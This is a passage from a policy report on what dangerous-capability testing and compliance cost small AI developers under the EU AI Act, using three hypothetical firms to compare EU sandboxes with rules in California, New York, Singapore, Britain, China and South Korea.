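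Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores and n is the number of questions. The range runs from 8 points worse to 4 points better, so Firm C's model could easily be the more capable. With 5,000 questions, the range would narrow to between about 4 points worse and 0.1 points worse, which would support Firm C's case. At the January 2025 price of 30 cents a question, asking both models 5,000 questions would cost $3,000.

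Almost any developer can therefore afford the computing. Getting thousands of good questions about a particular danger would be harder. Firm C would also need tests for the other dangers, and a cyber benchmark would cost far more to run.

If all of this worked, Firm C could save perhaps about €180,000 for one danger, on the rough estimate used earlier. But a new firm whose first model is unusually strong might need the money most, and it is the least likely to find a reference model.

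### Estimates of what compliance costs

The best-known figures on the Act's cost for small firms date from before the EU decided to regulate general-purpose models. In 2021 the think tank CEPS led a study for the Commission that priced the proposed rules for high-risk systems. The study estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the study's figures to argue that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the highest figures applied only to firms that had none of the required processes in place. They disagreed about how much of the work companies would have done anyway.

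Neither figure includes dangerous-capability testing, because the 2021 proposal had no equivalent of Article 55. Judging by the study, the Omnibus does appear useful for firms with high-risk systems, because it lets more SMEs simplify quality management, which was the largest item in the dispute.

Surveys provide little evidence about testing. In a 2022 survey by the German organisation appliedAI and several national AI associations, about a third of 113 AI start-ups expected their systems to count as high-risk. That shows how worried they were about the Act, but not what they would spend on it. In autumn 2025 the European Commission consulted small firms on its whole package of digital reforms and received 106 written replies. It reports that the various groups it consulted broadly agreed on the need for simpler rules and lower compliance costs, but this doesn't show what testing a model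 would cost.

For the AI part of that package, the Commission estimated total savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It relied mainly on its own analysis and did not carry out a formal impact assessment, reasoning that the changes were technical and left no real policy options to compare. It also said the changes would not affect the substantive requirements for AI systems. The savings would come from changes such as simpler documents and fewer registrations, not from less model testing.

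Actual savings may be lower than estimated, because the estimate is for the November 2025 proposal and the final law keeps some requirements that the Commission wanted to remove. Providers must still register systems used in sensitive areas that they have concluded are not high-risk, although the form is shorter. The law also keeps a weaker version of companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI.

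Even the original figure is small per firm. If the 8,250 newly eligible companies received all the savings, each would get about €36,000 to €52,500, but they would share the savings with SMEs, large companies, public authorities and the public. €52,500 is little more than a tenth of the yearly cost of a four-person testing team paid at AI Security Institute rates.

### Too little relief, or too much?

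While the Code was still in draft, trade groups complained that it did too little for small firms. ACT | The App Association, which represents app developers, wrote of the third draft in 2025 that SMEs were "still being sidelined in practice". The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* noted that the third draft dropped many concessions from the second draft's copyright section. It asked the AI Office to assess the continuing cost of compliance and to simplify the process further for firms with few resources.

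Both groups were commenting on a draft, so their complaints may not apply to the final Code. On dangerous-capability testing, though, the final text supports the view that the relief makes little practical difference. A firm with 200 staff can have a smaller committee and a shorter report, but it needs the same virology expertise as a larger firm. No public estimate shows what Article 55 would cost such a firm, so the institute's request for a cost assessment still makes sense.

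Other critics think the EU has gone too far. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider digital package as a serious rollback of people's rights. Their objection was reasonable for high-risk systems, because the Omnibus delayed the main rules by a year or more. People who apply for jobs through automated screening, for example, will wait longer for protection. Lawmakers shared some of the concern about accountability and cited it as a reason for keeping the registration requirement.

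The case is weaker for dangerous-capability testing, because the Omnibus did not change Article 55. The Code's permission for small firms to submit less detailed reports is a better reason to worry about weaker protection. A firm testing a model's pathogen or hacking capabilities for the first time is more likely to make mistakes, such as stopping its runs too early or mistaking refusals for a lack of ability. The AI Office would find those mistakes most easily in the details that a small firm is allowed to leave out. It can ask for the full records, but it may see no reason to after reading a short report.

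## Do regulatory sandboxes make testing easier?

Regulatory sandboxes can help a small firm understand its legal duties, but they provide few of the resources that make dangerous-capability testing expensive. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm develop or try out a product under a regulator's supervision before full release. The AI Act requires every EU country to have at least one for AI. None of the European sandboxes with published results appears to have tested a model for dangerous capabilities.

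### From application to exit report

The European Commission adopted detailed rules for AI sandboxes on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, includes their recitals. The procedure is easiest to follow in the Commission's draft from a year earlier, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), although the final articles may differ in places.

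Suppose Firm A, which builds on another company's model, wants to sell a tool that screens CVs:

1. Firm A applies, describing the tool and the problem it wants help with. Under the draft, the tool must not be on the market yet, or must be due for a substantial change.
2. The authority has three months to decide, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58*. It considers the legal or practical difficulty, how much other firms could learn from the case, and how innovative and well developed the proposal is. SMEs with an office in the EU get priority if they meet the criteria, and a rejected firm can appeal.
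3. The firm and the authority agree a sandbox plan, which sets the objectives, methods, timetable and safeguards.
4. Firm A develops and tests the tool while officials supervise and advise it. They can suspend the work if they find a serious risk that the firm cannot reduce.
5. The authority writes an exit report and, if the firm asks, provides written proof of what it did.

Assessors have to take the exit report into account favourably, which may speed up their check. But the report does not certify that the tool is legal, so Firm A still has to show that the tool meets the Act's requirements.

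SMEs take part in sandboxes free of charge, apart from exceptional costs that the authority must tell them about in advance. Under the final rules, authorities can charge other companies the actual cost of the service, so a firm that grows into a small mid-cap can lose its free place.

Even a free sandbox place takes staff time. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project* (2026), a report on a trial that the German network regulator ran with two other authorities, recommends that firms provide full planning documents, software that is ready to test, and a competent contact with enough time for the project. If one of Firm A's 12 people spent half their working time on this for five months, it would cost about £18,000 at the £85,000 salary used earlier.

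### Fines and liability

Article 57 protects a firm from administrative fines for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to its sandbox plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authority responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. If Firm A's tool mishandled applicants' personal data, for example, the firm would be protected from a data-protection fine only if the data-protection authority had been involved.

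The firm remains liable for any harm it causes to other people. If Firm B tested its model's hacking ability in a sandbox and the model broke into a stranger's website, the owner could still claim compensation. Prosecutors could also bring a case, because Article 57 protects firms only from administrative fines. This protection is much narrower than the safe harbour that Brundage and colleagues recommended for good-faith safety research.

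It is less clear whether the protection would help Firm C, which could face a fine of up to €15 million for failing to test its own model. Article 57 refers to breaches of the Act as a whole, so Firm C could argue that the protection covers this fine. But sandbox plans are for AI systems, such as chatbots, so the AI Office could reply that Firm C had never received or followed any guidance about testing the underlying model.

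The protection from fines could still improve safety by making firms more willing to show regulators worrying results. A firm that reports a dangerous capability has less to fear inside a sandbox than outside one, though it still risks having the authority stop the project.

### Trials with real users

The AI Act also lets firms test high-risk systems on real users before release, either inside a sandbox or, under Article 60, outside one. Firm A could ask several employers to use its tool on real job applications. Outside a sandbox, the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products) would have to approve Firm A's testing plan. In most cases the applicants would have to give informed consent, and Firm A would have to be able to reverse or disregard the tool's decisions. A trial can last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to another six.

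In July 2026 the European Union opened this route to AI in more regulated products, such as medical devices. It also let national governments set up similar trials for products under separate safety laws, such as cars and aircraft.

These trials are poorly suited to dangerous-capability tests because the Act defines them as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A hacking test, for example, measures how a system could be misused and should be run on an isolated network.

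Firms don't need a sandbox to get permission to test a model in-house. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the AI Act, the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model or system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act therefore did not stop Firm B from testing its model in-house. Other laws, such as those against computer misuse, still apply.

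### A later deadline for national sandboxes

EU countries originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. The July amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027 and allow countries to meet it by sharing a sandbox.

Many countries needed the extra time to set up their sandboxes. In August 2025, only Spain had an AI sandbox running, according to a count by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern, cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans.

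The new deadline leaves little time before the rules for standalone high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027. Suppose Firm A's country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and Firm A applies at once. If the authority takes the full three months to reply, Firm A will enter one month before the rules start. If its project then takes about five months, as the German pilot's did, it will finish in April 2028. Firm A would have to delay its launch or go ahead without the exit report.

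Countries may also run their sandboxes to different standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have far more resources than others, and that firms may deliberately choose the less strict ones. The Commission later adopted detailed rules meant to prevent this through common admission criteria, shared templates and recognition of results across the EU, but these rules can't provide more engineers for a small country's regulator.

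### The AI Office's own sandbox

The July amendments also allow, but do not require, the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox with priority for SMEs and small mid-caps. The office does not appear to have announced an opening date.

This sandbox would cover only systems that the AI Office alone supervises. These are mainly systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

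Firm A would therefore have to use a national sandbox, because its model comes from another company. Firm B would too, because its fine-tuning is too small to make it the provider of the model it downloaded. Firm C could apply to the AI Office with a chatbot built on its own model. But if it sold a system for running a power grid or a medical device, it would have to go to a national authority, because the amendments exclude critical infrastructure and regulated products from the office's remit.

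An EU-level sandbox would be the most promising source of help with dangerous-capability testing. The AI Office, which enforces Article 55, could use a sandbox plan to share its contractors' threat models and tests with Firm C. However, the amendments don't require this, and they cover the chatbot without mentioning the testing duties for the model behind it.

### What sandboxes have produced so far

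Spain ran the EU's first AI sandbox. Firms had a month from 23 December 2024 to apply (Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, *The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service launches the first call*, 2024). The ministry received 44 applications, and the applicants included 18 SMEs and six start-ups. Twelve high-risk systems entered in April 2025, and 11 had finished by the closing event on 12 June 2026.

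*Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, describes three stages. Participants received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked them against the AI Act. The document does not give staff numbers or test results, and it is weak evidence of how much the firms gained because the government is describing its own project.

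The sandbox's most useful product may be its guides, because firms that did not get in can use them too. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published two introductory guides, 13 technical guides and a checklist. They explain the rules for high-risk systems on subjects such as risk management, data and cybersecurity. The OECD, an international policy organisation, notes that the guides are not binding. Firm A could use them to prepare its CV tool, but they would not help Firm B test whether its model can plan a cyberattack, because the cybersecurity rules are about protecting a system from attackers.

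The German pilot was much smaller. It worked with two medical-device companies for about five months in 2025. It did no technical testing, because both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could legally use. It focused mainly on how the AI Act overlaps with the laws on medical devices and data protection. Each company received an exit report with recommendations and a roadmap.

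Even this limited advice to two firms involved eight bodies: the three authorities that started the pilot, and a state justice ministry, three AI organisations and a research centre that supported them. The Bundesnetzagentur expects that sandboxes will not have room for every interested project.

Norway's data-protection authority has run a sandbox for AI and privacy since 2021. It accepted four of 25 applicants in its first round, including the state welfare agency, which wanted to predict how long people on sick leave would be away from work. The authority helped the agency examine whether it could lawfully use people's records for this, and published its conclusions. As in Spain and Germany, the work was about compliance, and there is no sign that anyone tested for dangerous capabilities.

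All three sandboxes moved slowly compared with the development of AI models. Firm B updates its model every two months, so it would have released seven versions between the start and end of the Spanish sandbox. Advice on how to document a product might still apply after those updates, but a test result for the first version would be weak evidence about the seventh.

### Britain's evidence on funding

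The best evidence that sandboxes help small firms comes from finance. Britain's financial regulator opened a sandbox in 2016 where companies could try new services on real customers under supervision. The economist Giulio Cornelli and three colleagues studied its effect on fundraising. Firms entered in batches, so the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with similar firms that had not entered. Entrants raised about 15% more capital afterwards and were about 50% more likely to raise any.

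The likely explanation is that the regulator's involvement gave investors more information about the firms and reduced the cost of dealing with regulation. The comparison is imperfect because the regulator chose which firms to admit and may have picked those that investors would have liked anyway.

The study measured funding but did not measure safety. An AI sandbox might have a similar effect on investors, and the extra capital could help Firm B pay for testers. But the firm could equally spend the money on sales staff, and an investor impressed by an exit report on data protection may never ask about biological misuse.

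### Where a small firm could get what it lacks

| What the firm lacks | What a sandbox offers | Other help from the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the law | Free guidance from the regulator | Published guides |
| Biology and hacking specialists | None guaranteed | Possible support from the AI Office for small firms that sign the Code |
| Computing | A referral, or the authority's own facilities if it has any | AI factories |
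| A secure place to test | A referral, or the authority's own facilities if it has any | Some testing facilities and innovation hubs |
| Deep access to a supplier's model | None | Limited technical access for high-risk systems |

The Commission's final rules encourage authorities to provide testing facilities or refer firms to them, and they treat the lack of a testing environment as one reason to admit a project. The recitals of the December 2025 draft contained neither point. Under the final rules, Firm B can apply to a sandbox on the grounds that it has nowhere safe to run a hacking test.

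A sandbox might still reject Firm B. The Bundesnetzagentur thinks a sandbox should take cases with a legal uncertainty that matters to many companies and that a lawyer could not resolve. Firm B's lack of a virologist is a serious problem, but not a legal uncertainty.

Firm B does have one legal question of this kind, which is whether cheaply removing a model's refusals would make it the provider of a new model. Other companies that fine-tune open-weight models would also benefit from the answer. But a national sandbox could not settle the question, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The AI Office's sandbox would not be open to Firm B.

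Lawyers also disagree about how far sandboxes should focus on high-risk systems. Ahern (2025) describes sandboxes as support for future providers of such systems, and FARI (2025), a Brussels AI institute, argues that the role of sandboxes in compliance also supports that focus. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) stresses that Article 57 does not restrict sandboxes to high-risk systems. This is correct, so the provider of an ordinary chatbot can apply. But an authority with a dozen places will probably favour products that have more legal duties for it to explain.

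#### Computing from AI factories

The EU's AI factories, which are centres built around public supercomputers, come closest to supplying something a dangerous-capability test needs, because start-ups and other small firms can apply for free computing time. The $36,000 estimated earlier for a test would buy 14,400 hours on an H100 chip at $2.50 an hour. If an AI factory gave Firm B that much time, the firm could run its open-weight model there and save most of the computing bill. It would first have to ask whether it could run a model that does not refuse requests against practice targets, because a shared public computing centre might reasonably decline to host such a test.

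Firm A would gain almost nothing from free supercomputer time, because its supplier's model runs only on the supplier's machines and Firm A would still pay the same price per token. Firm C could use the free time but needs it least, because testing costs it little compared with training.

#### Testing facilities and innovation hubs

Testing and Experimentation Facilities let companies try AI in settings such as hospitals, farms and factories. A firm that makes software for surgical robots could use one to check whether its product works with real equipment. Testing whether a chatbot could help someone grow a virus would require very different staff and safety rules.

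European Digital Innovation Hubs are regional centres that help small firms and public bodies adopt digital technology by offering advice, training and a chance to try products before buying them. A hub with good security staff might help Firm B set up an isolated test network, but it is much less likely to have someone who can judge whether a virology protocol would work.

The Bundesnetzagentur wants sandbox operators to tell companies when one of these services would suit them better. Otherwise, a firm that needs computing time could wait three months for a decision on a sandbox place that doesn't include any.

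#### Access to someone else's model

A sandbox does not give Firm A any right to a version of its supplier's model that doesn't refuse requests. Article 25 of the Act helps slightly, by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. Firm A could use this requirement to get what it needs to check its CV tool for accuracy. It would struggle to use it to demand a model without refusals for a biology test, because the rules for high-risk systems don't require that test.

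#### Sharing the tests themselves

Sandboxes could also reduce costs by producing tests for other firms to use. Article 58 calls for them to help develop tools that measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the Commission's draft would require authorities to publish useful benchmarks online. Publication would work well for a test of whether CV software treats applicants fairly, but authorities would need to share dangerous biology questions privately, with firms that can keep them secure.

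### The December 2026 recommendation

In early December 2026, EU governments agreed a non-binding Council recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general, not just those for AI. The Commission had proposed it on 9 September (Divissenko, 2026, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*).

The recommendation asks governments to set clear conditions on who can take part, who is liable, how to protect confidential information, and how a product moves to market afterwards. It encourages cross-border sandboxes and procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) also reports that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

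An exemption would not help Firms A and B, which have no duty to test, and a non-binding recommendation cannot release Firm C from Article 55. None of the reported principles would provide specialists, computing power or access to models.

The recommendation's call for guidance on collecting results from sandboxes and judging how well they work could be more valuable. If governments recorded each firm's tests, the results and any changes the firm made in response, researchers could start to measure whether sandboxes make AI products safer.

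## How do other countries treat small developers?

None of the laws and schemes described here would require Firm B or Firm C to test its model for dangerous capabilities. California and New York reserve their main duties for developers with very large training runs and revenues. Singapore and Britain offer voluntary help with testing or market trials. China expects public AI services of any size to pass a safety assessment, but the assessment is for forbidden content. South Korea's law applies to firms of all sizes, but its safety duties start at a high compute threshold.

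### California's two thresholds

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, provides the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's threshold. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

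| Duty under SB 53 | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report on each new model, with its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes, with summaries of risk assessments |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
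| Protect staff who report catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes, with an anonymous reporting channel |
| Publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

Under California's SB 53, a smaller frontier developer can meet all of its duties without running any dangerous-capability tests. Even a large developer has considerable freedom because it writes the framework it must follow. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that the law requires neither red-teaming nor independent audits. An earlier version would have required audits from 2030. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers dropped that requirement and raised the revenue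 threshold to address opponents' concerns.

SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The gang in the hospital scenario would be directing the attack itself, so even extensive help from a model would probably fall outside the definition.

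Firm C's training run used 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The firm would have to spend about $170 million on computing to cross that threshold. It would still count as a smaller developer because its turnover is only €20 million. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no product would also count as smaller, since the revenue test measures sales.

Firm B is further below the threshold. The model it downloaded took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the firm's own fine-tuning adds almost nothing. The answer would be less clear if Firm B fine-tuned a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 counts both the original training and later changes when it defines a frontier model, but it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used. Under the second definition, Firm B would stay exempt.

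California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also accepted that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state might then need another law. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

#### A public computing plan without a budget

SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster with staff to run it and train its users. Under the law, a consortium would design the cluster, but that provision takes effect only if the state funds it.

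The state has not done so. StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reported on 1 December that CalCompute had been dropped from the state budget in a May review. An independent group then formed the consortium with the state agency's approval. Its report on California's existing computing resources and who needs more is due by 1 January.

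CalCompute therefore has no computing time to give Firm B. If California does build the cluster, companies may not get priority, because the consortium is mainly considering the needs of universities, non-profits and community organisations. A state report of 16 November recommends using CalCompute to help independent researchers test advanced models. According to StateScoop, the money would come from a surcharge on the fees developers pay to independent verification organisations. A small firm that hired one of these organisations would help pay for the cluster even if the firm could not use it.

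#### Proposals to cover every developer

California may not keep its size exemption in its current form. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) recommends baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. Companies would also need independent safety testing during training, development and deployment.

It is unclear how widely these proposals would apply. Read literally, they would require Firm B, which now has no duty at all, to pay for outside tests of a model it fine-tuned for $730. But the same announcement describes the independent oversight as meant for powerful models, so lawmakers could apply the standards to all developers and the testing to only a few.

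California has begun to organise the supply of testers. SB 813, which became law on 9 September 2026 according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), creates a framework for independent verification organisations. A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a state register of AI auditors. A larger pool of recognised testers might lower prices, but that would take time.

### New York follows California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Its thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue are now the same as those in California's SB 53, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley.

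A smaller frontier developer will have to publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents. It gets 72 hours to report most incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and a firm with nobody on duty at weekends could find the shorter deadline hard to meet. Large developers must also file a statement about their ownership at least every two years and pay a fee towards the regulator's costs.

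The original RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million on computing in total. Firm C's $17 million training run would have exceeded the first threshold, but the firm would have been well short of the second. The original Act also counted models made by distillation as frontier models. Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger one, and it can produce a capable model with little compute. The amendments removed that provision, along with the requirement for an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

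The RAISE Act appears to have no equivalent of CalCompute. It exempts Empire AI, a public-private research partnership, and accredited New York universities doing academic research, but not start-ups. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them. The regulator can add reporting requirements without a new law, so the duties of smaller frontier developers could grow.

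Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under an accord signed with the White House in September. The accord does not affect a firm like B or C, because all six companies are far larger.

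Congress could still override the state laws, as the White House urged it to do in March 2026. That would change little for Firms B and C, because the state laws currently impose no requirements on them.

### Singapore finds firms a tester

Singapore's scheme addresses the difficulty of finding competent testers. Its technology regulator, IMDA, and the non-profit AI Verify Foundation began a pilot in February 2025 that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Changi General Hospital, for instance, tested a tool that works with medical reports.

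The pilot became a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. It aims to help firms prepare to adopt AI, inform testing standards and build a market for testing services, according to the OECD's entry on the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). Firms can join when they are ready. IMDA also widened the scheme to cover AI agents, data leaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the AI will read (Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025)).

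Unlike in the EU's sandboxes, no regulator supervises the product in Singapore's sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation says participants get neither regulatory approval nor a software environment to test in, though they can use its open-source libraries. It is unclear whether Singapore subsidises the testers' fees, so Firm B would need to agree a price before relying on the scheme.

The testers look at finished applications. *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* (Galvez, 2026) describes projects in healthcare, recruitment and services involving children, and contrasts them with work on abstract model risks. Firm A's CV-screening tool would fit in well. Firms B and C could have their chatbots checked for leaks and prompt injection, but could not have the underlying models tested for dangerous capabilities.

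Singapore also offers Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for evaluating language models. The website Singapore: The Improbable Nation lists it among IMDA's projects. Firm B could run such a toolkit on its own machines without paying for a licence. A voluntary starter kit explains which tests to run on an application and how to run them.

Free software removes only part of the cost. In the pilot, which covered ordinary business applications, human experts proved essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results (Singapore Economic Development Board's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*). Testing for biological misuse needs rarer experts, and there is no sign that the testing firms in the scheme employ them.

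A newer Singaporean scheme, AI TAP, will recognise testers with proven technical skills, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). This could help a company of 12 people, which has little way of telling a good evaluator from a bad one. The scheme's usefulness for dangerous-capability testing would depend on whether it checks for expertise in biology or hacking, which a good tester of customer-service bots may not have.

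### Britain's planned AI Growth Lab

Britain has no general law that makes AI developers test their models. Its proposed AI Growth Lab would be a sandbox for products that existing rules hold back. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sought evidence on the proposal between October 2025 and January 2026 (*AI Growth Lab*, 2025).

The Lab would let a firm sell or use an AI product under temporarily modified rules while officials monitored the results. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Lab would focus on sectors the government chose, and ministers could make some of the rule changes permanent through secondary legislation. The minister Kanishka Narayan described closely supervised trials "in live markets" in a written answer of 5 June 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

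In December 2026, it was still unclear whether the government had legislated for the full version of the Lab. A minister told the House of Lords in March that the government intended to introduce legislation (Parallel Parliament (2026)). According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), an advisory version started on 9 June with a pilot in legal services, and the government was aiming to legislate for the full version in the last quarter of the year.

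Even a fully working Lab would do little for dangerous-capability testing, because its trials, like the EU's real-world trials, would involve real users. The Lab could help Firm C earn money from a product that current rules block, and that money might pay for testers. Britain helps both firms more directly through the AI Security Institute's free testing software.

### China tests what a service will say

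China comes closest to requiring the same tests from everyone. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2026) took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports the 2023 Interim Measures, the regulations that directly govern generative AI services (Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and regulators can use it when such services register.

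It contains no compute threshold and no exemption for small firms. A provider is any organisation or individual that offers generative AI to the public through an app or an API. If Firm A sold a public chatbot in mainland China, it would count as a provider despite having trained no model. One of the few requirements that vary with size is that the number of people monitoring the service must suit its scale.

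The provider first builds three sets of questions:

- At least 2,000 questions test whether the service produces unsafe content. They have to cover 31 listed risks, with 50 questions or more on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 or more on each of the others.
- At least 500 questions are ones that the model should refuse.
- At least 500 are ones it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and ethnicity. They catch a model that passes by refusing everything.

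Staff then draw at least 1,000 questions at random from the main set and check the answers by hand. They also use software to check the answers to at least 1,000 questions. In each check, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. In samples of at least 300 questions from each of the other two sets, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

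This is a lot of work for a small firm, but Firm B could do it with its existing staff and some legal advice, whereas it would have to hire people to do a serious biology test. If each question takes ten minutes to write and check, the three sets take 500 hours, or about three months for one person. Reading 1,600 answers by hand at two minutes each takes another 53 hours. The computing would cost under $1,000 even at the January 2025 price of 30 cents a question. The provider has to update the questions at least once a month, so the work is ongoing.

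The 31 risks cover subjects such as subversion, separatism, discrimination, trade secrets, defamation and privacy, but none is the ability to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Questions about bombs or pathogens could fall under the headings on terrorism, national security and other illegal content, but CSET's translation shows that the test measures what the service outputs. The standard requires no elicitation and no comparison with human experts, so the test does not measure a model's underlying ability.

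The scoring is also too lenient on severe harms, because the 90% pass mark is an average over all 31 risks. If a firm writes the minimum 50 questions about terrorism in a set of 2,000, a model could answer all 50 unsafely and still score 97.5%, provided its other answers were safe. A regulator worried mainly about offensive or politically forbidden text might accept that average, but one unsafe answer about a pathogen could matter more than a hundred insulting ones.

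If Firm C sold in both China and Europe, it would have to complete the Chinese assessment as well as comply with Article 55. It could reuse some of the assessment's questions to test its safeguards in Europe, but little else. CSET's editors doubt how far China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely its AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

### South Korea delays the fines

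South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It has rules for firms of every size, but its most demanding safety duties apply only above a compute threshold. Article 32 requires safety measures for high-performance AI, while Articles 33 to 35 cover high-impact AI, meaning systems used in sensitive areas (Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). A system can fall under both sets of rules.

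South Korea's enforcement decree sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as California's, but has no revenue test. If Firm C trained a model ten times larger, California would excuse it from most duties because of its low sales, whereas South Korea could apply Article 32 in full. Firm B and Firm C are both below the threshold at their present size. They could still have duties if they sold a product for a high-impact use, and providers of generative AI have to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

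Firm C might also need a representative in South Korea. According to the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, a foreign company may need one if its AI services brought in at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year. With a turnover of €20 million, Firm C could easily pass that threshold. It would then have to pay for a representative even though it had no duty to test.

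Small firms also get more help than in the other places described here, at least on paper. Article 17 gives SMEs priority in government support for AI. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, calls for repealing that preference. Yoo (2026) reports that the government has set up a support desk for businesses, and in September 2025 the government promised consulting and financial support (Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*). This help seems to be for general compliance with the Act. For example, Firm B could ask the desk whether its product is high-impact.

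South Korea is also deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, until 22 January 2027 or later, except in exceptional cases. The maximum fine is 30 million won (Park, 2026), or about $20,000. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that firms can be fined for disobeying a corrective order or refusing an inspection, among other things. Even after the grace period, the maximum fine would be less than the $36,000 estimated earlier for the computing in one round of tests. In the EU, Firm C could be fined up to €15 million for the same failure.

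### What a small developer faces in each place

These exemptions are much less useful to a firm that also sells in Europe. Firm C would still be subject to Article 55 if it moved to San Francisco or Seoul, and it could avoid the tests only by giving up its European customers or keeping its model below the EU's threshold. For Firm B, location mainly affects what help it can get.

| Place and status in December 2026 | Trigger | Duty on a small developer | Help offered |
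|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53: in force | Over 10^26 FLOP; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | None below 10^26 FLOP; above it, basic reports, incident reports and staff protection | CalCompute, planned but without state funding |
| New York, RAISE Act: starts 1 January 2027 | Same as California | None below 10^26 FLOP; above it, basic reports and incident reports, usually within 72 hours | No public computing plan |
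| Singapore, assurance sandbox: running | Firm chooses to join | None | Introduction to a specialist tester, starter kit and open-source toolkit |
| Britain, AI Growth Lab: legal powers uncertain | Firm would apply | None | Supervised trials under relaxed rules |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025: in effect | Offering generative AI to the public | Content assessment with at least 2,000 questions and a 90% pass rate | None in the standard |
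| South Korea, AI Basic Act: in force, most fines deferred | 10^26 FLOP for Article 32; sensitive uses for high-impact rules | No Article 32 duties below the threshold; user notices, and further duties for high-impact products | Priority for SMEs, support desk, and promised consulting and funding |

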